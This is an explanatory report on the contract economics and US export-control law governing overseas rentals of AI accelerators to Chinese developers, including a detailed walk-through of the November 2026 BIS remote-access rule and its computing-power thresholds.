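Prepayment helps the provider buy chips, but the customer can lose the money if the provider fails. A separate setup fee, such as the one in Sydney, covers work that may be useless to anyone else, including a custom network and security design. If a customer prepays nothing for a dedicated cluster, the provider needs its own money or a willing lender.

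Datasection had little money. At the end of March 2026, it still had to pay $773 million for servers for its Japanese and Australian projects (*Notice of Revision to Consolidated Earnings Forecast*, 2026). Three months later, its total assets were worth about $205 million and it had less than $5 million in cash (*Consolidated Financial Results for the First Quarter*, 2026). It was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion through an unnamed investment firm, but w.media reported that its agreement with the firm did not guarantee any funding. A customer renting from a company in this position needs a right to end the contract if the chips do not arrive by a fixed date.

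### Delivery, uptime and resale

A good delivery clause sets a test that the cluster must pass, a deadline, and compensation for delay. It mainly protects the customer, but the customer can also cause the delay. In Japan, Datasection's customer did so by asking for changes to the clusters, the network and the security design. It then agreed to pay about 14.3% more for the additional order to help cover Datasection's costs, according to the company's *Notice Regarding the Revision of Consolidated Earnings Forecast* (2026). Without a delivery clause, the parties have to negotiate such costs afterwards.

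An uptime clause sets the share of hours for which the machines must work and usually gives the customer a refund if they don't. For training, a promise about each server is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose that each of 1,250 servers works 99.9% of the time and that failures are independent. The chance that all of them are working at a given moment is:

0.999¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 29%

Spare servers and frequent saving of the model reduce the damage from server failures, but a developer that rents a training cluster also needs an uptime guarantee for the whole cluster. Without an uptime clause, the customer may be renting bare machines and paying for its own repairs.

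A rental contract may allow resale, which protects a customer that has reserved more computing power than it needs. It may instead ban resale to protect the provider, which otherwise may not know who is using its chips. If the contract has no resale clause, the named customer may not be the real user.

Computing power can pass through several companies before it reaches the customer. For its additional order, Datasection bought the use of another company's servers through a firm that NowNaw had set up, then sold it to the customer through NowNaw. By August 2026, the same person headed both NowNaw and that firm.

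That month Datasection withdrew, effective 1 April, and NowNaw agreed to pay it $35 million, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026). The parties based this fee on the gross profit Datasection expected over the remaining 18 months. The fee was only about 6% of the roughly $600 million the customer would have paid in that time, so Datasection probably earned a thin margin as a reseller. The notice also refers to risks that NowNaw bears towards the customer, which suggests the customer may have kept the capacity.

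### Export-control warranties and changes in the law

In an export-control warranty, the customer typically promises that it is not on a US blacklist, that it has disclosed its ultimate parent, and that it will not use the chips for banned purposes. If the customer lied, the provider can claim damages, but an unlawful rental is still unlawful. The customer also needs the provider to warrant that it acquired the chips legally. A provider that refuses probably cannot document where its chips came from.

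Datasection has not published its warranties. It says its projects comply with all applicable laws, and Ishihara said the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips, according to MEXC.

The clause on changes in the law has to specify who may end the contract and who pays for chips that no longer have a customer. According to the same article, Datasection can cancel its agreements if US–China rules tighten. It would then not have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law, but it would lose the rent, and the article does not mention any payment from the customer.

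Ishihara was confident that he could find another customer and said operations might stop for about a week at worst. If the contract doesn't cover changes in the law, who bears the loss depends on general contract law in the country whose courts have jurisdiction, and a lender cannot know the outcome in advance.

Landlords face the same problem even when they own no chips. DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters took to be ByteDance, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. In October 2026 it obtained about $3.67 billion more in financing for its Johor sites. A lease may require rent even if the tenant can no longer obtain chips, but a tenant with no use for the building has a strong reason to renegotiate.

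### A provider's cash flow over three years

The following example is based on Datasection's prices. In May 2026 Datasection (2026) agreed to buy 635 servers with 5,080 B300s for about $325 million. Suppose that a provider buys the same cluster and that:

- the customer pays $150 million a year for three years, close to the Sydney rate per chip, and a setup fee covers the network;
- running costs are $50,000 per server, or $32 million a year;
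- the provider borrows 80% of the price, $260 million, at 10% interest and repays it in three equal yearly payments;
- the provider supplies the other $65 million itself.

The yearly loan payment is:

$260 million × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻³) ≈ $104.6 million

The cluster brings in $118 million a year after running costs. Without debt, that would recover its price in about 2.8 years. With the loan, the provider keeps about $13 million a year, or $40 million over the contract, which is less than the $65 million it put in.

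The provider therefore makes its profit after the third year, once it has repaid the loan. A two-year extension at the same rent would bring in another $236 million, which explains why a provider would want the right to extend. Server contracts in China can have similarly thin margins. Bee Assistant agreed to pay about 3.06 billion yuan for servers and signed a service contract worth 4.61 billion, according to Zhitong Finance's *Bee Helper (301382.SZ) subsidiary signs 3,062 billion yuan computing power server purchase* (2026). The difference has to cover power, space, interest and profit.

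If a change in the law forces the customer to leave after twelve months and the customer owes nothing further, the provider loses $300 million of expected rent and still owes the lender $181 million.

| What happens after month 12 | Provider's cash in years two and three, after loan payments |
|---|---|
| The customer stays | $27 million gain |
| A new customer pays the same rent after three idle months | $11 million shortfall |
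| A new customer starts at once but pays 30% less | $63 million shortfall |
| A new customer starts after three months and pays 30% less | $89 million shortfall |

In each of these cases, the provider still owns the cluster at the end. If it instead sells the cluster after twelve months, it needs 56% of the purchase price to repay the lender and 72% to also recover its own money. A sale at half the purchase price leaves $19 million of the loan unpaid, and the provider loses the $52 million of its own money that it has not yet recovered.

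An exit fee of 20% of the remaining payments, like the one in the Shenzhen contract, would bring in $60 million. Together with a sale at half price, the fee would repay the lender and cut the provider's loss to about $10 million.

The provider could also earn more by renting to a new customer. At the index price of late November 2026, this cluster would earn about $320 million a year, more than twice the contract rent. Ishihara's confidence is therefore reasonable when a single provider loses a customer in a tight market. However, a change in US rules can remove many Chinese customers at once, and their providers then compete for the same replacements.

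### Lease or service

Accounting rules determine how much of a rental contract appears in the customer's published accounts. Under the international standard, IFRS 16, a contract is a lease if the customer controls the use of identified equipment for a period, and a service otherwise. For the contract to be a lease, the customer must receive nearly all the benefit from the machines and decide how they are used, and the provider must have no real right to swap them for others.

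A contract to rent computing power by the hour from a shared pool is normally a service contract. But a contract for a cluster that one customer specifies and uses alone may be a lease, even if the parties call it a service agreement, as Datasection does.

If a three-year contract at $150 million a year is a lease, the customer records a debt equal to the present value of the fixed payments, about $373 million at 10% interest, and a matching asset that it writes off over the three years. If the contract is a service, the customer records only each year's expense and no debt for future payments. Lease debt also excludes payments that depend on use, and companies may treat leases of twelve months or less much like services.

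Two developers with the same computing power can publish very different accounts. A developer that leases reports equipment, depreciation and debt, so it can look like an owner. If it buys services instead, its long-term commitments may not be visible unless it discloses them in the notes.

MiniMax's cloud expenses show what its computing cost in each period, but not how many chips it used, where they were, or how long it must keep paying. MiniMax's and Zhipu's accounts leave little room for depreciation. Because leased equipment also produces depreciation, neither company is likely to have had large, long leases of dedicated clusters in the periods covered.

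## The legal position before November 2026

Before 19 November 2026, a foreign cloud company could usually rent advanced Nvidia chips to a Chinese developer without a US licence. In May 2026 Tan called such rentals perfectly legal, even when the chips were in data centres inside the United States. This view relied on statements that BIS made between 2009 and 2014, long before cloud companies built clusters of thousands of accelerators for a single Chinese customer.

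### Why access was not an export

The argument has three steps:

1. The EAR control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, which are goods, software and technology. This follows from the wording of the regulations.
2. Giving a customer access over a network moves no item. In an advisory opinion to a company that had asked about cloud computing, BIS (2009) wrote that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".
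3. Access alone therefore needs no licence. BIS concluded in the same opinion that the service was not subject to the EAR, so the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

BIS added that the provider is not normally the exporter of results that a foreign customer downloads, because the customer gets the main benefit from them. For an AI developer, those results include the finished model. But if the provider sends the customer controlled software, or technical help that is not public, the EAR apply to that part of the service.

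In a later opinion, BIS (2014) considered online stores whose customers use software without downloading it. BIS reaffirmed its position in that opinion, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). DeButts (2014) thought this opinion, BIS's third on the cloud, completed the guidance on how providers could lawfully serve customers abroad.

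These opinions support a large AI rental less than they appear to. BIS bases each advisory opinion on the facts one company supplies, and it warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company that asked in 2009 had described a shared pool of machines whose operator could not see what customers were running. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) pointed out that BIS's first two opinions covered only a limited range of situations.

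INF Tech's rental in Indonesia was quite different from the situation in BIS's 2009 opinion, because Indosat had already lined up INF Tech as the customer when it bought the chips. BIS's main reason still applied, since no chip went to INF Tech, but several of the facts behind the opinion were absent.

### Limits on renting before the new rule

The EAR restrict what US persons do as well as what they ship. US persons include companies organised under US law, and American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so an American engineer at a Malaysian cloud company has to obey the limits personally. BIS explained in 2009 that US persons needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even if the service itself was outside the EAR. Knowing included being aware that such a use was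 highly probable. BIS later extended the limits to military-intelligence users in China and several other countries.

The Entity List, BIS's main trade blacklist, had less effect on renting. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company items subject to the EAR, but a company that uses a chip remotely does not receive it. Treasury sanctions can go further because they can prohibit services, as BIS noted in 2009.

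BIS could also restrict access by attaching conditions to the export of a chip or computer. In 2009, exporters could send certain computers abroad without a licence only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, including over a network. BIS said this limit still applied if the owner used the computers for a cloud service, unless it was impossible to tell which machine each customer was using.

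In January 2026 BIS attached a similar condition to sales of the H200 and comparable chips to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. But Tan says BIS had not historically used its power to limit access to chips in other countries.

BIS went a little further in its May 2025 guidance on training AI models. It warned that a licence could be necessary if a company knew that a model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another arms-embargoed country. The warning covered sales of chips to cloud providers, support from US persons, and changes in the use of chips that a provider already had. BIS considered that such a change of use could be an in-country transfer even if the chips stayed in the same data centre.

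The press release announcing the guidance warned about Chinese AI models in general. The guidance itself was narrower, and a provider could still rent out chips to train an ordinary commercial chatbot.

BIS issued two other advisories the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework, Issues Strong AI and Advanced*. One contained its warning about Huawei chips. The other listed signs that a buyer might divert chips, such as giving no installation address or being unable to confirm that a data centre had the necessary infrastructure. BIS also expected companies to check cloud providers before dealing with them, as Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* explains.

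### When a rental is really a purchase

The argument that access is not an export protects a rental only if the provider really owns and controls the chips. If a Chinese company pays for servers, decides where they go and keeps them when the contract ends, it has acquired them, even if the parties call the payments rent. The headquarters test then applies, so the seller needs a licence wherever the servers are located.

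| Question | Ordinary rental | Sign of a disguised purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the servers? | The provider, from its own money or a loan | The customer, which pays most of the price in advance |
| Who loses if their value falls? | The provider | The customer |
| Who can move or sell them? | The provider | The customer, or a company acting for it |
| Who has them after the contract? | The provider | The customer, for little or no further payment |

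No single sign is conclusive, but several together would be hard to explain in a genuine rental. Customers also prepay in genuine rentals, and they can account for a dedicated cluster as a lease while the provider still owns it.

A provider based outside China may still be Chinese under the headquarters test. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed for chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Johnson calls Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, a Chinese company. If its real headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers would have needed a licence even for chips that never left Southeast Asia.

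### Attempts to restrict access

In the October 2023 rule that introduced the headquarters test, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS also requested comments on, among other things, how it could deal with customers who rented computing power to develop AI models with dangerous capabilities. It did not restrict such rentals at that point.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce based the proposal on the president's emergency economic powers, not on export controls, and it would not have covered an independent foreign provider such as Indosat. The department had not adopted the rule when President Biden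 left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

The more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with some exceptions. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors and establishes new* (2025) explains that the rule also introduced controls on the unpublished parameters of closed AI models.

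These controls could have affected rentals directly, because a Chinese developer that trained such a model abroad on US chips would have needed a licence to bring its parameters to China. But the controls covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about eleven times as many as the example training run used. They also exempted models with published parameters, including many of the leading Chinese ones.

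Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the research company Kharon, BIS said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The announcement led companies to ask BIS whether the headquarters test still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test to a different section of the EAR (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). That guidance concerned companies that receive chips and did not mention a general ban on remote access.

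Congress meanwhile considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign customers' use of controlled chips over the internet much as it regulates exports. The House passed one version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, then passed a revised bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate was not known to have voted on it by early December. The bill itself would not ban any rentals, because BIS would first have to write rules under it. Unlike BIS's existing powers, it would clearly cover data centres inside the United States.

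BIS was also reviewing overseas access in 2026. In August The Next Web described US efforts to map how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips and who owned the companies involved. The review imposed no new duties on providers, but officials knew about the rentals for months before they restricted them.

### Whether BIS needed a new law

Supporters of the bill saw a gap in BIS's power to regulate remote access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main legal basis for the EAR, defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item, and BIS had written that a cloud provider does neither. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that BIS's newer chip controls drew attention to this perceived gap and helped the bill pass the House.

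The opposing argument is that BIS can already restrict rentals by controlling chip exports. A cloud company in Malaysia has to import its accelerators, and the 2018 Act lets BIS control exports according to who will use an item and for what purpose. BIS can therefore refuse a licence, or attach conditions to it, if the buyer plans to rent the chips to a Chinese company. Tan agrees that BIS has this power over foreign data centres. The House vote does not disprove it, since Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about an existing power or to widen it.

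BIS has a weaker case when the chips are already installed. A change of end use or end user counts as an in-country transfer, so BIS can argue that a transfer occurs when a data centre starts working for ByteDance. But the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and ByteDance uses the chips without receiving them.

BIS has the least power over chips in the United States. Tan notes that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company.

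BIS's November 2026 rule regulates the delivery and transfer of chips but does not redefine access as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position without completely overturning it.

The 2018 Act makes the rule harder to challenge in court because it exempts export controls from most of the ordinary grounds for court review and from the usual duty to consult the public first. Johnson reports that Commerce cited the Act to issue the rule without prior consultation.

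### The dispute over earlier deployments

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. It also tells data centres that already supply significant computing power to such companies to obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

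Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier deployments significant but contestable. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing*, the existing requirement covers chips destined "to or for" a company with Chinese headquarters. Much could depend on how "for" is read. It could cover only chips that the Chinese company will receive, perhaps through an agent, or it could also cover chips that a Malaysian company buys to serve one Chinese customer. The broader reading would make some past rentals unlawful even without the new rule.

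BIS's own statements count against that reading. In its 2009 opinion, BIS told providers that they need not ask about nationality. Its May 2025 guidance was limited to training linked to weapons or military intelligence, which would make little sense if every large rental to a Chinese company already needed a licence. In its press release on the new rule, BIS (2026) describes "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with controls on physical shipments, which implies that the two had differed.

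Before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from renting computing power to Chinese developers, according to Wiley Rein. Even John Moolenaar, a leading supporter of the rule who chairs the House committee on China, treated the earlier rentals as a gap in the law. He said that China had exploited "loopholes" for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

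The 90-day demand raises a separate problem. If a data centre has served ByteDance since 2025 and continues to do so, neither the use nor the user of its chips changes, so it is hard to identify a transfer that needs a licence. BIS threatens to restrict such a data centre's future supply but does not mention a fine for continuing. BIS may doubt its power over installed chips, or it may only have wanted to give providers time to apply.

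BIS would have its best case against a provider that bought a cluster for one Chinese customer. INF Tech's rental is an example, because the server maker knew the chips were for INF Tech. Lawyers nevertheless considered the deal lawful at the time. A cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese developer has a stronger defence, because the chips were not intended for that developer when they left the seller.

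BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case and can seek a penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be about $200 million for INF Tech's racks. The EAR's ban on knowingly using an unlawfully exported item also covers financing or servicing it. If BIS's broad reading prevailed, a lender that refinanced such a cluster or a non-Chinese customer that took it over could therefore be liable for its own dealings with the chips.

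## How to apply the November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, companies that sell AI chips or rent them out have had to check two new US licence requirements. The first applies worldwide to chips for data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. About 760 H100s or 220 B300s are enough to reach that limit. The second applies to advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US.

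BIS calls the chips "Super Intelligence" or "SI" semiconductors because a recent executive order uses that term in place of "artificial intelligence". They are ordinary AI chips, and the test does not depend on how capable the customer's model is.

### The test in order

Both requirements apply only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. For each such event, the questions are:

1. Is the chip covered?
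2. Is the customer, or its ultimate parent, headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau?
3. Does the data centre, alone or together with linked sites, supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to such customers?
4. Does the exporter or operator have "knowledge" of this?
5. Is the computing power for anything other than a commercial recommender system?
6. Is the data centre in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and is the buyer headquartered outside the United States?

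If the first five answers are all yes, the transaction needs a licence wherever the data centre is. In the five countries, a covered chip needs a licence even if the data centre has no Chinese customers.

The October 2023 headquarters test still applies. A Chinese company that takes delivery of the chips needs a licence for even the first one, because the 12,000,000 limit applies only to computing power supplied remotely.

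### Chips, customers and knowledge

Most of the hardware the rule covers falls into two classes of the EAR's control list, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers related products, software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The rule applies to AMD's accelerators as well as Nvidia's. The H20 is probably outside the rule, because Nvidia designed it to fall just below the limits of 3A090 and Washington restricted it through a separate order to the company.

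The EAR's *de minimis* provisions often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled US content from US controls. The November rule removes that exemption when the supplier knows of a prohibited use, so a covered US chip remains covered inside a server made in another country.

The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect access", so it applies equally to a Chinese developer that has no contract with the data centre and rents through a Japanese reseller. If Tencent is the final customer for Datasection's 10,000 B300s in Sydney, those chips will supply it with 45 times the limit, even though the contract runs through NowNaw.

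"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a company's deliberate failure to ask. A server maker cannot claim ignorance if a new Malaysian company orders 5,000 chips, has no other visible business and refuses to name its customer. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether persons in Country Group D:5 or Macau directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

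A recommender system chooses which products, videos or posts to show each user. BIS exempts commercial ones, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could cover a large part of what ByteDance or Alibaba does with accelerators. But it applies only to the worldwide control, so a Malaysian provider that orders new chips for a ByteDance recommender still needs a licence because of the chips' destination.

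The November 2026 rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model parameters, so a developer that has trained a model abroad does not need a licence under that control to bring the model home.

### Shipments to the five countries

BIS chose the five countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, that is, of chips ending up with someone other than the declared buyer. The licence requirement covers shipments into each country and transfers within it, and has no 12,000,000 threshold. If a Malaysian cloud company orders a single B300 server to analyse scans for local hospitals, the shipment needs a licence unless another exception in the EAR applies.

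The exception for US companies applies when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the exception depends on monthly reports and implies that the US company files them, but Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor does. For a Microsoft data centre in Johor, that could be the company that ships the servers.

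Other countries also need checking, because the rule restores earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Commerce has warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

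### Case-by-case review

BIS reviews applications under the worldwide control case by case. This gives applicants a better chance than a presumption of denial, under which BIS normally refuses, but it does not guarantee approval.

As a result, a Chinese company may find it easier to rent a Blackwell chip than to buy one. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restricted case-by-case review of sales to China to chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and TPP below a set limit. The B300 exceeds both limits, so an application to sell it to a company in China still faces a presumption of denial. But a Norwegian provider that applies to rent it to the same company gets case-by-case review.

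BIS may attach conditions similar to the customer screening it required for H200 sales. That screening focuses on companies on US blacklists or with ties to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A lender should therefore check both that a provider has a licence and what conditions the licence carries.

### A later change of use

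Even if chips were delivered lawfully, the provider can need a licence later to rent them to a different customer. Suppose a Norwegian provider buys 1,000 B300s for a games company in Seoul, loses that customer a year later and offers the chips to Alibaba. The server maker did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this, but the provider needs a licence before Alibaba starts using the chips.

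BIS places this duty on the data centre's owner, its operator or any other party that makes the transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. A company that buys a second-hand cluster, or a lender that takes one over from a bankrupt provider, therefore has to run the test again before taking on a new customer. BIS's power to treat a change of customer as a transfer is open to dispute, but a provider that skips the test on those grounds risks a penalty and the loss of its future chip supply.

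### How many chips reach the limit

The number of chips needed to exceed the limit is:

N > 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip

The table uses dense speeds from the makers' data sheets, in trillions of operations a second, and the number format that gives each chip its highest TPP. Nvidia sells the B200 and B300 in eight-chip servers and in 72-chip racks, and each chip runs slightly faster in the racks.

| Chip | Speed × bit length | TPP | Chips that exceed the limit | Whole servers or racks |
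|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 servers |
| H100, H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 | 20,920 | 574 | 72 servers |
| B200 in a server | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 5,000 × 8 | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks |
| B300 in a server | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 servers |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |

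The limit for the B300 is easy to overestimate. Its 8-bit speed, which is no higher than the B200's, gives a limit of 334 chips, but its higher 4-bit speed cuts that limit by a third. Data sheets give rounded speeds, so a provider within a few per cent of the limit needs exact figures from the manufacturer.

The limit also allows less training with newer chips. Developers train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, but the B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for inference. A cluster of 222 B300s and a cluster of 757 H100s are both just below the limit, but at 16 bits the B300s do only about two-thirds as much arithmetic as the H100s.

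TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental doesn't affect whether it exceeds the limit. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s exceeds the limit even if it keeps them for only a week, but it could rent 750 for three years without exceeding it. DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s had a TPP 2.7 times the limit and completed the final training run in about two months. A cluster just below the limit would need about five months for the same run.

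Where reports give the number and type of chips, every overseas rental described earlier is well above the limit. ByteDance's roughly 2,000 B200s in Norway have about six times the permitted TPP, INF Tech's Indonesian racks nearly eight times, and ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster about 120 times.

A provider also has to add up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 120 B300s each would count together if the provider runs them as one pool. Internet connections alone probably would not make two buildings count together. But many cloud companies move work between sites automatically, so they may find it hard to show that any of their data centres is separate.

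### A $150 million rental

Moonshot's abandoned Indonesian deal was worth $150 million. Neither its length nor its hourly price is public, so suppose that it was for B300s in eight-chip servers, ran for three years and cost $7.19 per GPU-hour, the index price of late November:

$150,000,000 ÷ $7.19 ≈ 20.9 million GPU-hours

20.9 million ÷ 26,280 hours ≈ 794 chips

794 × 54,000 ≈ 42.9 million TPP

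That is about 3.6 times the limit. With B200s in servers, it would be 2.4 times the limit, and the same number of H100s would only just exceed the limit.

The assumptions about price and length hardly matter for Blackwell chips. A customer that rents 222 B300s, the most it can have below the limit, pays about $14 million a year at the index price and would take almost 11 years to spend $150 million. So a lender who sees only the value and length of a B300 contract can assume that a rental to a Chinese company for much more than $14 million a year probably needs a licence. Some contracts worth less per year also need one, because long contracts often have a lower hourly price.

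Moonshot is headquartered in Beijing and would use the chips to train and run language models, so the recommender exemption does not apply. An Indonesian provider that ordered new chips for this contract after 19 November would need a licence under the worldwide control and another authorisation for the shipment to Indonesia. BIS might handle both in one application. If the provider already had suitable chips installed, it would need a licence for the change of use.

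### A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary

ByteDance rents B200s in Norway through Spring (SG), a Singaporean subsidiary that counts as Chinese because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing. Nscale needs a licence by February 2027 to keep supplying the chips, unless ByteDance uses them only for recommendations.

Companies with mixed ownership are harder to classify. A Singapore start-up in which a Chinese investor holds 30% would not normally have a Chinese ultimate parent, but BIS expects suppliers to look into minority stakes too, because they may reveal who controls the company. A start-up that moved its registration to Singapore while its managers stayed in Shanghai might still be headquartered in China.

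A separate BIS ownership rule, easily confused with this one, extends the Entity List's restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by listed companies. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule suspended through 10 January 2027. The suspension does not affect the headquarters test.

### Two customers at one site

Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 120 B300s in the same building. Each company has about 6.5 million TPP, but together they have 13 million.

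The wording is ambiguous about whether to add customers' computing power together or count each customer separately. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "companies", which suggests adding it together. BIS's more detailed explanation and Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* both refer to "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. Morrison Foerster considers this one of the main points on which companies should send comments to BIS. Until BIS clarifies the wording, the cautious reading is to add up all the computing power that a site supplies to Chinese companies.

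Now suppose that one customer is Chinese and rents 300 B300s, while the other is a German carmaker that rents 2,000. The carmaker's chips don't count towards the limit, but the rule may still affect them. BIS applies the control to chips "destined for use in data centers" that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and does not clearly limit it to the chips those companies will use. Read literally, the rule would require the provider to get a licence for any further accelerators it orders for the carmaker at that site. The carmaker therefore has a reason to ask who else rents chips there.

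### One cluster for recommendations and training

A company such as ByteDance could rent 400 B300s, use them for recommendations during the day and train a language model on them at night. The cluster's full 21.6 million TPP counts, even though training takes up only half the hours, because at night the customer can use the whole cluster for a purpose that is not exempt.

A fixed division is easier to defend. If the customer can train on only 100 of the 400 chips, it has 5.4 million TPP for training, which is below the limit. This assumes that BIS leaves the exempt chips out of the total. The division would also be hard to rely on if the customer's engineers could move jobs freely between the two groups.

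The type of model also may not show what the training was for. Companies increasingly use large language models to understand the posts and videos that their systems recommend. If a company trains such a model for its recommender and later puts it into a chatbot, the training arguably served both purposes. A provider that sees only how busy its chips are cannot tell what the training is for, so it would have to rely on the customer's statements or get permission to inspect the work.

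### Chips already installed

The rule applies to older chips too, because it covers changes of use after the original export. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS told genuine data-centre operators in May 2026 that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using advanced chips they already had. But this guidance covered only operators that otherwise complied with the EAR, so it gives little protection to a provider that fails to get a licence the November rule requires.

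Suppose that a Singapore data centre has had 1,000 H100s since 2023. Its position depends on when, and how far, a Chinese customer uses them:

| Use of the H100s | Position under the worldwide control |
|---|---|
| ByteDance has used 800 since 2025 | Provider needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| A French company used 800 until ByteDance took them over in January 2027 | Provider needs a licence before ByteDance starts |
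| ByteDance has used 700 since 2025 and adds 100 in January 2027 | Provider needs a licence before the addition takes ByteDance over the limit |
| ByteDance has used 700 since 2025 and adds none | No licence needed, because 700 H100s have 11.1 million TPP |

The table assumes that ByteDance does not use the chips for recommendations and that the site has no other Chinese customers. If the provider sold the servers to another company in Singapore, the sale would need a licence even without a Chinese customer, unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States or another exception applied.

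Read literally, the rule could also require Chinese cloud companies to obtain a US licence to rent out older chips inside China. BIS applies the control to data centres "wherever located", and a Chinese cloud company with 3,000 A100s supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers. But BIS describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around export controls through data centres in third countries, and it has little practical means of making Alibaba Cloud apply for a licence.

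### A US-owned data centre

US ownership helps with only one of the two requirements. If Microsoft orders B300s for its own data centre in Malaysia, the exception for US-headquartered companies can exempt the shipment from the five-country requirement. If it then rents 300 of them to ByteDance to train a chatbot, Microsoft needs a licence under the worldwide control, just as a Malaysian provider would.

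The new control probably doesn't cover rentals to Chinese developers from data centres inside the United States, because renting out a chip that stays in the country involves no export, reexport or in-country transfer. The phrase "wherever located" might suggest otherwise, but BIS refers elsewhere in the rule to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres, which supports the narrower reading. The earlier limits on military and weapons-related work still apply.

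### Dates and existing suppliers

Because this is an interim final rule, BIS can still revise it after public comment, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | The 30-day relief for qualifying shipments already on their way ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments are due |
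| 17 February 2027 | The 90-day period for existing suppliers ends |

The 90 days apply only to data centres that already supplied more than the limit to Chinese companies before the rule's publication. BIS grants sellers no general grace period, although Johnson describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to get licences. A provider that signed a contract with Tencent in October but had not supplied any computing power by 19 November would also appear not to qualify.

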